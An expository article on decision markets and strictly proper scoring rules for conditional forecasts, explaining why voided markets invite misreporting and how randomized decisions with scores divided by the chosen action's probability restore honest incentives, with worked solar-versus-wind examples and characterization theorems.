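# Randomized decisions and inverse-probability scoring of conditional forecasts

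## Forecasts about actions that may never be taken

A conditional forecast gives the probabilities of the outcomes that would follow each action a decision maker might take. For example, a company choosing between solar and wind power may want to know the chance of a profit from each, and a board may want to know where the share price would go with and without its chief executive. Whoever collects such forecasts would like to pay for accuracy, but this is harder than in ordinary forecasting. The decision maker takes only one action and never learns what the others would have led to, so forecasts about those other actions can't be checked. The problem is worse because the forecasts help determine which action the decision maker takes, which gives forecasters some influence over which of their own forecasts can be checked.

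Researchers in mechanism design, the part of economics and computer science that devises rules for self-interested participants, have found a way around this problem. The decision maker draws an action at random, giving every action some chance of being chosen, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action drawn. Although acting at random is an odd thing to ask of someone who wants advice, it addresses problems that arise when people apply the usual way of paying for forecasts to decisions.

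### Paying for an honest probability

A scoring rule assigns a forecast the score S(p, w), where p is the reported probability distribution and w is the outcome that occurs. A forecaster who believes the distribution q but reports p has an expected score equal to the average of S(p, w) over the outcomes, weighted by q(w). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting q maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

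The two definitions differ greatly. As Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a flat fee of $5 for any forecast is proper, because an honest forecast earns as much as any other. But the fee gives nobody a reason to be accurate. Other natural formulas are not even proper. Suppose the payment is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by exaggerating and reporting that rain is certain.

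The quadratic score removes the temptation by subtracting a charge that grows as the forecast becomes more concentrated:

S(p, w) = 2p(w) − Σ p(v)²

where the sum runs over all outcomes v. Honesty earns Σ q(v)² in expectation, and two lines of algebra give the cost of departing from it:

Expected score of report p under belief q = 2 Σ q(v)p(v) − Σ p(v)²

Honest expectation minus this = Σ q(v)² − 2 Σ q(v)p(v) + Σ p(v)² = Σ (p(v) − q(v))²

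A misreport therefore lowers the expected score by the squared distance between the report and the belief. The forecaster who believes 70% and reports 90% lowers their expected score by 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, from 0.58 to 0.50. A misreport of one percentage point lowers it by only 0.0002, so the incentive to report honestly is strict but very weak near the forecaster's true belief.

For two outcomes, *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives a loss of (p − q)², half as much, because its version (the Brier score) counts only one of the two probabilities. It also treats the score as a penalty to minimize, a convention that most of the recent literature has adopted, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Work on decision markets treats scores as money the forecaster receives, so higher is better.

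The quadratic score is one of many strictly proper scoring rules. Chen and colleagues restate a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery that each such rule corresponds to a strictly convex function g, whose curve bends upwards everywhere. A forecaster who believes q and reports it expects to earn g(q). If the forecaster reports some other p, the expected score is the height at q of the tangent to the curve at p. This is less than g(q), because the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at the point of contact. For the quadratic score, g(q) is the sum of the squared probabilities in q.

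### From one forecaster to a market

With several forecasters, paying each one separately leaves the decision maker with a pile of differing opinions and no rule for combining them. Ordinary betting markets do combine opinions, but they work badly when few people want to trade. The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed the market scoring rule to get past both troubles. The market opens with some initial forecast, and traders arrive one after another and replace the standing forecast with their own. When the outcome is known, as *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) sets out, each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one before it:

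Net score = S(pᵢ, w) − S(pᵢ₋₁, w)

The previous forecast is already fixed when a trader reports, so subtracting its score doesn't change which report is best. If S is strictly proper, reporting honestly is still the only best choice. Under the quadratic score, an honest trader expects to earn the squared distance between the previous forecast and the trader's belief. A trader who makes the forecast worse can lose money. Anyone who disagrees with the current forecast expects to profit by changing it, so Chen and colleagues interpret the last forecast as the market's consensus.

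Even in ordinary prediction markets, the guarantee covers only traders whom economists call myopic, who consider one report at a time and ignore its effect on their later profits. A trader who can report more than once may want to mislead the others early on, wait for them to follow, and then collect the reward for a large correction.

### One row for each action

When a decision is at stake, the forecast is a table with one row for each action and one column for each outcome, and each row is a probability distribution. Chen and colleagues write P for the reported table and Q for the table a forecaster believes. The decision maker applies a decision rule to the final table. The rule is a function R, announced in advance, that turns a table into a probability for each action, and R(P, a) is the probability of taking action a after forecast P. A decision rule has full support if it gives every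 action a positive probability whatever the forecast. The obvious rule, which gives probability one to the action with the best-looking row, does not have full support.

The theory makes strong assumptions about the people filling in the table. They are risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average payment and not how much it varies, and they have no other interest in the outcome. This excludes a forecaster who owns a wind farm or would simply enjoy seeing solar win; Chen and colleagues cite Boutilier's 2012 work on compensating experts with such preferences. Forecasters can influence the outcome only by influencing the choice of action, and they already hold their beliefs, so nobody has to pay them for research. They are also myopic in the sense above. Each of these assumptions makes honesty easier to obtain, so a payment scheme that fails even when they all hold cannot be expected to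 do better with real traders.

### Hanson's voided markets

Hanson was working on markets as a source of policy advice well before he wrote about market scoring rules. In *Policy Markets*, a page from April 1996, he used the example of whether re-electing Bill Clinton would make war more or less likely. When people can bet on war, with all bets called off if Clinton loses, the price estimates the probability of war if he is re-elected. The price in a second set of bets, called off if Clinton wins, estimates the probability of war if he loses. Voters can then compare the two prices.

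Conditional bets can be set up to cancel automatically if the condition isn't met. Suppose a trader buys an asset worth $1 if Clinton wins and war follows, and pays for it with a fifth of an asset worth $1 if Clinton wins. If Clinton loses, both assets are worthless, so neither side gains or loses from the trade. If Clinton wins, the trader has in effect paid 20 cents for an asset worth $1 if war follows.

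By 1999 the idea had its present name, decision markets. In *Decision Markets*, slides for a talk, Hanson (1999) applied the same construction to gun control and crime, and listed other pairs of choices and outcomes, such as school vouchers and test scores. The proposal amounts to one conditional market per action. After the decision, the market for the action taken pays out and the markets for the other actions are void.

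Hanson warned in his slides about deciders who know more than the traders. If a board keeps its chief executive only when it has private good news, the share price conditional on keeping the executive will look high for that reason, whatever the executive contributes. This makes the price hard to interpret even if traders report their beliefs honestly. A separate weakness of the proposal is that traders may not want to report honestly, and Hanson had not analysed their incentives.

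Chen and colleagues show the weakness with the company choosing between solar and wind. It runs a quadratic-score market for each, will invest in whichever the final forecast makes more likely to be profitable, and voids the other market. One forecaster is left to report. The probabilities of a profit are:

| Action | Standing forecast | Last forecaster's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
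| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The last forecaster thinks the market badly overrates solar and has wind about right. If the forecaster reports honestly, solar falls to 1/3 and the company invests in wind. The solar market is void. The wind market pays out, but the forecaster did not change the wind row, so the net score is zero whatever happens.

Now suppose that the forecaster reports the true belief about solar and adds the lie that wind has no chance of a profit. The company invests in solar. If solar makes a profit, the forecaster's net score is (2/3 − 5/9) − (4/3 − 5/9) = −2/3, and if it makes a loss the same calculation gives +2/3. The forecaster believes that a loss has probability 2/3, so the expected payment is

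(1/3)(−2/3) + (2/3)(2/3) = 2/9.

The lie about wind costs nothing, because the wind market never pays out.

The figure 2/9 is also the squared distance between the two solar forecasts, (1/3)² + (1/3)², which is the full reward an ordinary prediction market would have paid for this correction. The forecaster knows that solar is a poor bet, but reporting this honestly would lead the company to choose wind and void the only market in which the knowledge was worth money. The company instead invests in solar, which the forecaster believes has a 1/3 chance of profit, when wind would have had a 2/5 chance. The company would have chosen solar on the standing forecast anyway, so in expectation it pays for a correction that doesn't change its decision, and it also gets a false row about wind.

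A subtler lie also works. The forecaster could leave wind at 2/5 and report 41% for solar, just enough to keep solar ahead. This time the misreport is in the market that pays out, so it lowers the forecaster's expected payoff, but only by about 0.012, to about 0.21.

Other traders can correct a misleading report only if they trade after it. With wind marked down to zero, a newcomer whose own forecast for wind was 2/5 could restore the wind row, steer the company to wind and expect 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 for doing so. But every market that guides a decision has to close, and whoever reports last faces the choice in the example. The problem is less clear for earlier forecasters, because their reports affect the decision only through how later traders respond to them.

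Written out, the expected score of a single forecaster under the voiding scheme shows where the trouble comes from:

Σ R(P, a) × [expected score of row P(a) under belief Q(a)], summed over the actions a

The report P affects both the score and R(P, a), the probability that row a is scored at all. A strictly proper rule makes honesty best when P affects only the score, as in an ordinary prediction market, where a forecast of rain doesn't affect whether the weather is observed. Here a forecaster can misreport, accepting a slightly worse score to raise the chance of being scored on a row with a higher expected score.

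With the same numbers, a forecaster who works alone, with no earlier forecast to beat, has a reason to lie. This forecaster receives the plain quadratic score for the chosen action. If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses wind and the expected score is (2/5)² + (3/5)² = 0.52. If the forecaster understates wind's prospects, the company chooses solar and the expected score is (1/3)² + (2/3)², or about 0.56. Solar is worse for the company but has the higher expected score because its outcome is easier to predict.

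Chen and colleagues credit this intuition to Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who in 2010 analysed a decision maker that consults one forecaster and always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that under this rule, no way of scoring the forecasts can make honesty about every action the forecaster's uniquely best report. According to Chen and colleagues, the result covers every deterministic decision rule. It does not exclude payments under which honesty is merely as good as any other report, such as the flat $5 fee. But a decision maker who wants to give forecasters a positive reason to be honest about every action, including the ones that look bad, cannot always take the one that looks best.

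## Dividing the score by the probability of the action taken

Hanson's voided markets fail because a forecaster's report changes the chance that each row of the table counts. Drawing the action at random and dividing the score by the action's probability removes these chances from the forecaster's expected earnings. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gave the first construction of this kind for a decision market. It answered a question left open by *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011), which was whether any randomized decision rule could be paired with a score that gives traders good incentives.

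### How the payment works

Forecasters revise the table one after another until the market closes. The decision maker then applies the decision rule R to the final table F, which gives each action a the probability d(a) = R(F, a), draws an action with those probabilities, carries it out and waits for the outcome w. A forecaster who reported the table P receives

Payment = S(P(a), w) / d(a)

where S is any ordinary strictly proper score and P(a) is the row for the action drawn. In a market, the decision maker also subtracts the score of the previous forecast, divided by the same d(a). The other rows neither earn nor lose anything. A row for an action with a one-in-ten chance will therefore usually count for nothing, but if the action comes up, its score counts ten times over.

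To see what this does to incentives, take a forecaster who believes the table Q, with Q(a, w) as the probability of outcome w after action a. For this forecaster the chance that the decision maker draws a and that w then follows is d(a) × Q(a, w). The expected payment multiplies each such chance by the payment it brings:

Expected payment = Σ d(a) Q(a, w) × S(P(a), w) / d(a)

= Σ Q(a, w) S(P(a), w)

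with both sums running over all actions and outcomes. The probabilities of the actions have cancelled. What remains is the sum of the expected scores of all the rows, which is what the forecaster would expect to earn if the decision maker could somehow take every action and observe every outcome. Each row's expected score is highest only when the row matches the forecaster's belief, so the sum is highest only when the whole table does. Under the quadratic score, a false table costs the squared distance between report and belief in each row, added up over the rows, and an error about an unlikely action costs as much as the same error about a likely one.

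The lone forecaster in the solar and wind example therefore no longer gains by steering the company to solar. With the division, an honest forecaster's expected payment is 0.56 + 0.52, or about 1.08, whichever action the company favours.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded than others, students will concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark by that chance. Suppose an exam has two questions, the assistant grades the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and a student's answers deserve 5 and 9 points. The student's expected grade is 0.8 × 5/0.8 + 0.2 × 9/0.2 = 14, the same as if the assistant had graded both answers. In a decision market,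 unlike in the exam, the forecasts can change which one is likely to be scored. The probabilities still cancel, because they do so for any positive values, including ones that the forecaster has influenced.

Dividing by the probability of the action works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call this condition forecast-invariance. It means that once the action is fixed, the probabilities of the outcomes are the same whatever the forecast was. The condition would fail if a pessimistic forecast for wind power deterred lenders and so made wind power less profitable. The forecaster's belief about wind would then depend on their own report, and dividing by the probability of the action would not remove that dependence.

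### Solar and wind again

Suppose the company from the earlier example now takes the action with the better final forecast with probability 0.9, rather than always, and the other action with probability 0.1. The standing forecast still gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, and the last forecaster still believes the chances are 1/3 and 2/5.

If the forecaster reports honestly, wind stays ahead, so the company draws solar with probability 0.1. The forecaster has corrected only the solar row, and that correction has an expected score of 2/9 if the company draws solar. Dividing the score by 0.1 makes the expected payment 0.1 × (2/9)/0.1 = 2/9, the full reward an ordinary prediction market would pay.

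Suppose the forecaster is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance of a profit. Solar moves ahead and is chosen with probability 0.9, but dividing by that probability cancels the benefit to the forecaster. The solar row still has an expected score of 2/9. The wind row was right before the forecaster changed it, and moving it from 2/5 to zero has an expected score of −2 × (2/5)² = −8/25. The total is 2/9 − 8/25, or about −0.10, so the lie, which carried no penalty in the voided markets, now turns an expected gain into an expected loss.

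The table compares these reports with the subtler lie from the earlier example, in which the forecaster leaves the wind forecast unchanged and reports 41% for solar.

| Last forecaster's report | Probability of solar | Expected payment without division | Expected payment with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: solar 1/3, wind 2/5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 0 | 0.9 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
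| Solar 41%, wind 2/5 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Without division, both lies score far higher than honesty, even though the company now takes each action with positive probability. The honest forecaster scores above zero only when the company draws solar, which happens one time in ten. The subtle lie raises that chance to nine in ten and makes the forecast only slightly less accurate.

More randomness would help only if the company added a great deal of it. The lie about wind stops being profitable once the company gives the less favoured action a probability of about 0.29. The subtle lie stays profitable until that probability reaches about 0.49, when the company is practically tossing a coin and makes little use of the forecast. At exactly one half, the report has no effect on the draw, and the incentive to lie disappears. This agrees with a remark in Chen and colleagues' 2011 paper that an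 ordinary strictly proper score is enough when the decision rule is constant, meaning that it gives the same probabilities whatever the forecast.

Chen and Kash describe another case in which an ordinary score would be enough. A trader who is confident that the market will end up at the right forecast, whatever the trader reports now, sees the probabilities of the actions as settled and has no reason to try to change them. But this confidence is hard to maintain near the close of the market, when few traders are left to correct a false report.

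### Randomness without division

The solar and wind figures come from one decision rule and one set of beliefs. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that if a payment scheme applies an ordinary score to the action taken without dividing by that action's probability, some decision rule with full support will make a false forecast more profitable than an honest one. The result needs only the mild condition that, for some pair of outcomes, a somewhat wrong forecast of the one that is easier to predict has a higher expected score than a perfect forecast of the other.

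The quadratic score meets this condition. If success is certain after one action and has a 50% chance after another, an honest forecast scores 1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. A forecaster who gives the certain success only a 90% chance still scores 0.98.

The proof constructs a decision rule that rewards this mistake. Half the time, the decision maker ignores the forecast and draws from a fixed distribution that gives every action a chance, here an even split between the two. The other half of the time, the decision maker takes the certain action if the forecast for it is exactly 90%, and otherwise takes the action whose outcome is a coin toss. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the certain action a quarter of the time, and the expected score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. If the forecaster reports 90%, the decision maker takes it three-quarters of the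 time, and the expected score is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.86. Each action always has a probability of at least one quarter, so rare testing of an action can't explain the higher score. When the score is divided by the probability of the action taken, the honest forecaster expects 1.5 and the one who reports 90% expects 1.48.

Nobody would choose a decision rule like this one. The theorem shows that no ordinary score is safe under all rules with full support, but not that ordinary scores fail under every rule. A decision maker who wants to skip the division therefore has to check the particular rule in use. The company's rule in the solar and wind example fails this check, although it is a natural rule to choose.

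In another example from the same paper, the decision maker tosses a coin between two actions a third of the time. The event to be forecast has a 50% chance after the first action and a 25% chance after the second. The rest of the time, the decision maker takes the second action if the forecast gives the event a chance of 40% or less after the first action and 40% or more after the second, and takes the first action otherwise. Under the Brier score, written so that higher is better, the expected score is about −0.24 for an honest forecast and about −0.22 for a report of 40% for both actions. The false report is wrong about both actions but scores better because it makes the action with the more predictable outcome much more likely. When the score is divided by the probability of the action taken, the expected scores become about −0.44 for the honest forecast and −0.47 for the false one. Boeken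 and colleagues also prove in general that dividing a strictly proper score by this probability makes the honest forecast the only one with the highest expected score, given full support and forecast-invariance.

### Which probability to divide by

A market produces a series of forecasts, and each would lead to different action probabilities if it were the last. The scheme works only if the decision maker divides every score by the probability that the chosen action had when it was drawn, which depends on the final forecast. Scoring each forecast with the probabilities it would have produced restores the incentive to lie.

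Before the solution was known, Chen and Kash found an example from which they concluded that "simply adding randomness is not a panacea". Their decision maker chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success. If the forecasts are 80% and 70%, the decision maker takes the first action with probability 8/15 and the second with probability 7/15. The forecaster's score is minus the sum of the squares of the two forecast chances. If the action taken succeeds, the forecaster also receives twice the forecast chance for that action, divided by the probability of taking it under that forecast.

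Dividing the score by the probability of the action taken works for a single forecaster, because the forecast being scored is also the final one. It can fail in a market. Suppose the market's forecasts for two actions stand at 80% and 70%, and the next trader agrees with both. The trader should leave them alone and earn nothing, but reporting 75% for both actions has the highest expected net score, 0.005. That report makes the two actions equally likely, while the standing forecast's score, which is subtracted from the trader's, is still divided by the old probabilities of 8/15 or 7/15. Those no longer cancel the probabilities with which the actions are taken. If the decision maker divides both scores by the final probability of one half, the same report has an expected net score of −0.005, and the trader does best to leave the forecast alone.

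The harm to the decision maker is significant even though the sum is tiny, because a forecast of 75% for both actions contains no information about which is better. Chen and Kash show that this forecast is also stable, since another trader who believes 80% and 70% would have no reason to change it.

When forecasters report, they don't know exactly what they will be paid for each outcome, because the score is divided by the final probability of the action taken, and later traders may change that probability by changing the forecast. But the expected payment doesn't depend on the divisor, so forecasters don't need to predict it. They don't need to know the decision rule either. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), it is enough that they trust the rule to have full support.

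Chen and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper that the decision maker can study the final forecast before choosing the probabilities, as long as every action gets a positive one. The decision maker must still set the probabilities before the draw. A company that finds the final forecast overwhelmingly favorable to wind could give wind a probability of 0.97 instead of the 0.9 it had planned, and earlier forecasters would have had no reason to report differently.

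Whoever pays the forecasters must also know the probability of each action. This is easy for a decision maker who sets the probabilities and makes the draw, but harder when somebody else acts on the forecast, as when drivers choose their routes after a traffic forecast. The payer could estimate the probabilities from repeated observations, and Boeken and colleagues show that forecasters still do best by reporting honestly if the resulting estimate of the average score is right on average. They don't know whether such an estimate exists. In their simulations, the obvious method of dividing by the observed frequency of each action was biased in small samples, though the bias shrank as the samples grew.

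### Honesty for one forecaster and honesty in a market

Chen and Kash's score fails in a market, which shows that a payment scheme can be strictly proper for a single forecaster and still fail with several. Chen and colleagues therefore define strict properness separately for the two settings. In both, it is a property of the decision rule and the decision scoring rule together, because neither determines the incentives alone.

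With one forecaster, an honest table must have a higher expected score than any false one, as with an ordinary score. The decision maker uses the same report to set the action probabilities and to calculate the score.

In a market, the two uses may involve different forecasts. A trader reports Pᵢ, other traders report afterward, and the decision maker acts on the final forecast F. By changing Pᵢ, the trader might change F in ways that depend on how the others respond. Chen and colleagues make no assumption about those responses. They require an honest report to have a higher expected net score than any false report, even if the honest report leads to the final forecast that is worst for the trader and the false one leads to the best.

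This strong condition implies that the expected net score of an honest report can't depend on the final forecast. If it did, an honest report followed by one final forecast would earn less in expectation than an honest report followed by another, which the definition does not allow. The inverse-probability score satisfies the condition because its expected value depends only on the trader's belief, the trader's report and the forecast before it. The same property makes the score strictly proper for a single forecaster.

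The market definition also resolves the case of traders in the middle of the sequence, which was unclear in the voided markets. Such a trader may be able to predict exactly how later traders will react and what the final forecast will be. With division, this knowledge doesn't help the trader with the current report, because its expected payment is the same whatever the final forecast is.

A decision maker could instead keep a score that works for a single forecaster and stop subtracting the previous forecast's score. Chen and Kash note that this restores honest reporting among traders who treat their own report as the last. But the decision maker then pays every trader separately, so the cost grows with the number of traders. Chen and Kash suggest making the offer to just one trader, picked at random, every hour or day.

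### Traders who report more than once

All these guarantees apply to one report at a time. A trader who can trade again later can still mislead the others first, even when the score is divided by the probability of the action.

Consider the solar row alone, with the standing forecast at 2/3 and a trader who believes 1/3. Reporting 1/3 at once has an expected payment of 2/9, or about 0.22. Suppose the trader instead raises the forecast to 75%, a second trader takes this for good news and raises it to 85%, and the first trader then lowers it to 1/3. The first trader loses 0.125 in expectation on the false report but gains about 0.53 on the final correction, for a total of about 0.41. The trader gains from this scheme whenever the others move the forecast further from the trader's belief than the false report did and would have accepted an honest first report. If they leave the false report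 unchanged, the trader's two expected payments add up to the original 2/9. The manipulation carries over unchanged from ordinary prediction markets because the inverse-probability score gives the same expected payments.

Honest single reports therefore don't guarantee that a market will collect everything its traders know. Economists study that question with a more detailed model in which each trader receives a private signal, everyone knows how the signals and outcomes are statistically related, and the traders report in a fixed order. If the traders are myopic, an ordinary strictly proper prediction market ends up with all their information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which tests prediction markets with AI agents as traders, gives an example with three traders who together know the answer. If they are myopic and all know this about one another, they will reveal the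 answer once each has traded.

For traders who look ahead, Chen and colleagues cite a 2012 result by the economist Michael Ostrovsky. He showed that in any equilibrium, where no trader could gain by changing strategy, the forecast comes to include all the traders' private information as the number of rounds grows without limit. Traders can mislead one another only temporarily. But a market that guides a decision has to close at some point, and the result does not show how near the forecast will be to this limit after a fixed number of rounds.

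Chen and colleagues extend both results to decision markets, provided that a trader's signal about one action is independent of the outcomes of the other actions. A survey of wind speeds at a proposed site might meet this condition, since it provides little information about the profits from solar panels. Under this condition, the decision market gives traders the same incentives as a set of separate prediction markets, so the results for each of those markets apply to the whole table.

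Many signals would not meet this condition. News that the government plans to cut renewable energy subsidies is relevant to both solar and wind, so a trader's report in the solar row would also influence what others believe about wind. Chen and Kash describe earlier work by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami on pairs of related prediction markets, in which a trader may report falsely in one market to mislead someone in the other and then profit from the correction. A decision market with related rows offers the same opportunity. In 2014 Chen and colleagues left open the question of when such a market would combine all its traders' information.

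## Why every action needs a positive probability

Dividing the score by the probability of the action taken works however small that probability is, but the formula is undefined at zero. Chen and colleagues prove in their 2014 paper that no other payment works for a market if the decision maker rules out an action completely, even if the payment depends on the action, the outcome, the probabilities of the actions and every forecast in the table.

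### Beliefs about an action that will never happen

Suppose some final forecast leads the company to give solar a probability of zero. Two traders agree that wind has a 2/5 chance of a profit, but one believes that solar's chance is 1/3 and the other believes it is 2/3. A trader who believes the table Q and reports the table P has the expected payment

Σ d(a) Q(a, w) × S(d, a, P, w)

where d(a) is again the probability of action a, but S is now any payment formula at all. Every term for solar contains the factor d(solar) = 0, so the traders' disagreement about solar drops out. Any given report has the same expected payment for both of them, which means that the best report for one is also the best for the other. But a strictly proper scheme must make each trader's honest table that trader's only best report, and their honest tables differ.

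This argument holds whatever the size or form of the payment. Even if the company promised a million dollars for an accurate solar forecast, the promise would not raise anyone's expected payment. Othman and Sandholm had proved the result for decision makers who always take one particular action after a given forecast. The proof extends it to those who randomize among some actions and never take others.

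A single possible final forecast that rules out an action breaks the guarantee, because strict properness for a market requires honesty to be best whatever the final forecast is. A company that would drop solar only if the forecast for solar fell below 5% therefore loses the guarantee. A trader who thought such a forecast unlikely and beyond their influence would still do best to be honest, but traders do influence the final forecast.

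The proof as given covers scores whose expected value doesn't depend on the final forecast. To extend it to every scheme that is strictly proper for a market, Chen and colleagues pick one fixed table and subtract its score from every other score. The new scores have the required property, and no trader's net score changes, because each trader receives the difference between two scores and the subtracted score cancels.

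The argument needs two possible beliefs that differ only about the excluded action. If everyone knew that solar's chance of a profit was exactly ten percentage points below wind's, an honest forecast for wind would determine the forecast for solar, so the company could always choose wind. Chen and colleagues allow any table as a possible belief, which is reasonable when the decision maker doesn't know how the actions are related.

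### Every payment that works

When every action has a positive probability, dividing the score by the chosen action's probability is one of many payment rules that make honest reporting the single best strategy. The 2014 paper describes all of these rules with a strictly convex function, much as Gneiting and Raftery did for ordinary scoring rules, except that the function applies to a whole table of conditional forecasts.

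The function, written G, bends upwards everywhere, like the curve g for a single distribution, and gives the amount an honest forecaster expects to earn. A subgradient of G at P, written G′(P), is a table of slopes with one entry for each action and outcome. The slopes describe a flat surface that touches G at P and never rises above it. Where G is smooth, its ordinary partial derivatives can be used as the slopes. Where G has a kink, several flat surfaces fit, and any of them can be used. A:B means the sum of the products of matching entries in two tables A and B.

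A decision rule and a score are strictly proper together exactly when the rule has full support and, for some strictly convex G and some subgradient at each report,

S = G(P) − G′(P):P + G′(P)(a, w) / d(a)

It takes one line to check that such a payment works. The forecaster receives the first two terms whatever happens. The last term arrives with probability d(a) × Q(a, w), so the probability of the action cancels and leaves Q:G′(P). Altogether,

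Expected payment = G(P) + G′(P):(Q − P)

This is the height at Q of the flat surface that touches G at P. Like the tangent for an ordinary score, it is below G(Q) unless the forecaster reports honestly.

The harder half of the theorem is that no other payments work. For any strictly proper pair and a fixed report, the expected payment is a weighted sum of the entries of the forecaster's belief, with weights d(a) × S, so its graph against the belief is a flat surface. Each report gives one such surface, and a forecaster who chooses the best report is on the highest surface at their belief. The upper edge of a collection of flat surfaces is convex, just as the upper edge of a set of straight lines bends upwards.

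Let G be this upper edge. Only an honest report maximizes the expected payment, so the surface for report P touches G only at P, which makes G strictly convex. The weights d(a) × S are the slopes of that surface, so they form a subgradient of G at P. With these slopes, G′(P):P equals an honest forecaster's expected payment, G(P). The first two terms of the formula therefore cancel, and dividing the slopes by d(a) gives the original payment S.

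Simple division results when G(P) is the sum of g(P(a)) over the actions, where g is the convex function of an ordinary strictly proper score s. The scores s(P(a), w) can then serve as the slopes. Their sum, weighted by the reported probabilities, is the sum of the g(P(a)), which equals G(P), so the first two terms cancel and the payment is s(P(a), w) / d(a).

Other choices of G let the decision maker shape the incentives. A company that cares most about accuracy for wind could multiply g by three in the wind row, which would triple the expected penalty for an error there, whatever the probability of choosing wind. G also doesn't have to be a sum over rows, so the penalty for an error about wind can depend on what the forecaster says about solar.

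### Two versions of the formula

Chen and colleagues had published a slightly different formula in 2011. With n as the number of actions, their earlier version is

S = [G(P) − G′(P):P + n × G′(P)(a, w)] / (n × d(a))

Here the division by d(a) applies to the whole bracket, including the part that forecasters receive under the 2014 formula whatever happens. The expected payment is still the same, because the probability of drawing each action cancels the division by d(a). Each action therefore contributes 1/n of that part to the expectation, and the n contributions add up to the full amount. The actual payments under the two formulas are the same when all the actions are equally likely, but otherwise they differ.

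The quadratic score shows by how much. Let G(P) be the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table, so that the slopes are 2P(a, w). Suppose a lone forecaster believes and reports that solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, and the company takes wind with probability 0.9. The possible payments are:

| Action and outcome | Probability | Simple division | 2011 formula | 2014 formula |
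|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, profit | 0.03 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 5.59 |
| Solar, loss | 0.07 | 7.78 | 7.96 | 12.26 |
| Wind, profit | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Wind, loss | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Expected payment | | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

All three formulas pay 6.67 more for a loss on solar than for a profit, and 0.44 more for a loss on wind than for a profit. They differ only by an amount that depends on the action drawn and not on its outcome. They can differ in this way because the probabilities in each row add up to one. If the decision maker adds a constant c to every slope in a row, the 2014 formula pays c less whatever happens and c/d(a) more when that row's action is drawn, and these changes cancel on average. The choice of c doesn't affect the incentive to report honestly, but it does affect how much the payments vary.

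The same freedom means that the 2011 and 2014 formulas describe the same payment schemes, since a suitable choice of slopes turns either one into the other. However, the 2011 proof that every strictly proper scheme has this form assumes that the payment changes smoothly with the report. The 2014 proof does not need this assumption, but the 2014 paper covers only finite payments. This excludes the logarithmic score, which can give an infinite penalty when something happens that the forecaster called impossible, although Chen and colleagues say that extending the result to infinite payments is easy.

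### The exception for a single forecaster

A decision maker who consults only one forecaster has slightly more freedom to give some actions zero probability, because that forecaster's report is also the final forecast. A forecaster who disagrees with excluding an action can get it a positive probability by reporting something else.

For this case Chen and colleagues prove a variant of the characterization. The formula is the same, but the decision rule may give an action zero probability after a report P if all the slopes in that action's row are zero at P. With zero slopes, the expected payment from reporting P doesn't depend on the forecaster's beliefs about that action, as it can't if the action is never taken.

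The decision rule that Chen and Kash used to show how a market can fail is an example of the exception. It gives two actions probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success, p₁ and p₂. (If both forecasts are zero, the decision maker can toss a coin and pay nothing.) Chen and Kash's score comes from G = p₁² + p₂², whose slopes are 2p₁ and 2p₂ for success and zero for failure:

Payment after success = 2(p₁ + p₂) − p₁² − p₂²

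Payment after failure = −p₁² − p₂²

A forecaster who believes that the chances are q₁ and q₂ expects to earn

2(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂) − p₁² − p₂² = q₁² + q₂² − (p₁ − q₁)² − (p₂ − q₂)²

which is highest only for an honest report.

A forecast of 80% and 0% excludes the second action by giving it zero probability. The slope 2p₂ is zero there, as the theorem requires. A forecaster who believes 80% and 0% and one who believes 80% and 10% both expect a payment of 0.64 from reporting 80% and 0%, as in the proof for markets. But the forecaster who believes 80% and 10% can report that belief, which gives the second action a probability of 1/9 and raises the expected payment to 0.65. The same report would lower the other forecaster's expected payment to 0.63. Each forecaster does best by reporting honestly, even though one of the honest reports excludes an action.

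The example depends on having only two outcomes. Suppose an action could also end in disaster, and the decision maker still excludes any action with no chance of success. Two forecasts could both give an action no chance of success but disagree about the risk of disaster, and the decision maker would exclude the action under either one. Chen and Kash prove that no strictly proper score exists if two different tables lead to the same action probabilities and differ only in their forecasts for actions with probability zero.

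Even when the exception applies, at most one forecast about an action can exclude it if the forecasts about the other actions are held fixed. If forecasts of a 3% and a 4% chance of success both excluded the action, the expected payment for each report would be the same whether the forecaster believed 3% or 4%. The honest report therefore could not be the only best one in both cases. So even with a single forecaster, a decision maker can't drop every action forecast to have less than a 5% chance of success.

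Chen and colleagues prove that forecasts that exclude an action are rare in the sense of being nowhere dense, meaning that every region of possible tables, however small, contains a smaller region where all actions have positive probabilities. Their printed proof has a gap because it assumes that a limit of such forecasts also excludes the action. The characterization fills this gap. If forecasts that exclude an action came arbitrarily close to every point of some region, G would have zero slopes in that action's row throughout the region. G would then not change as that row varied, contradicting strict convexity.

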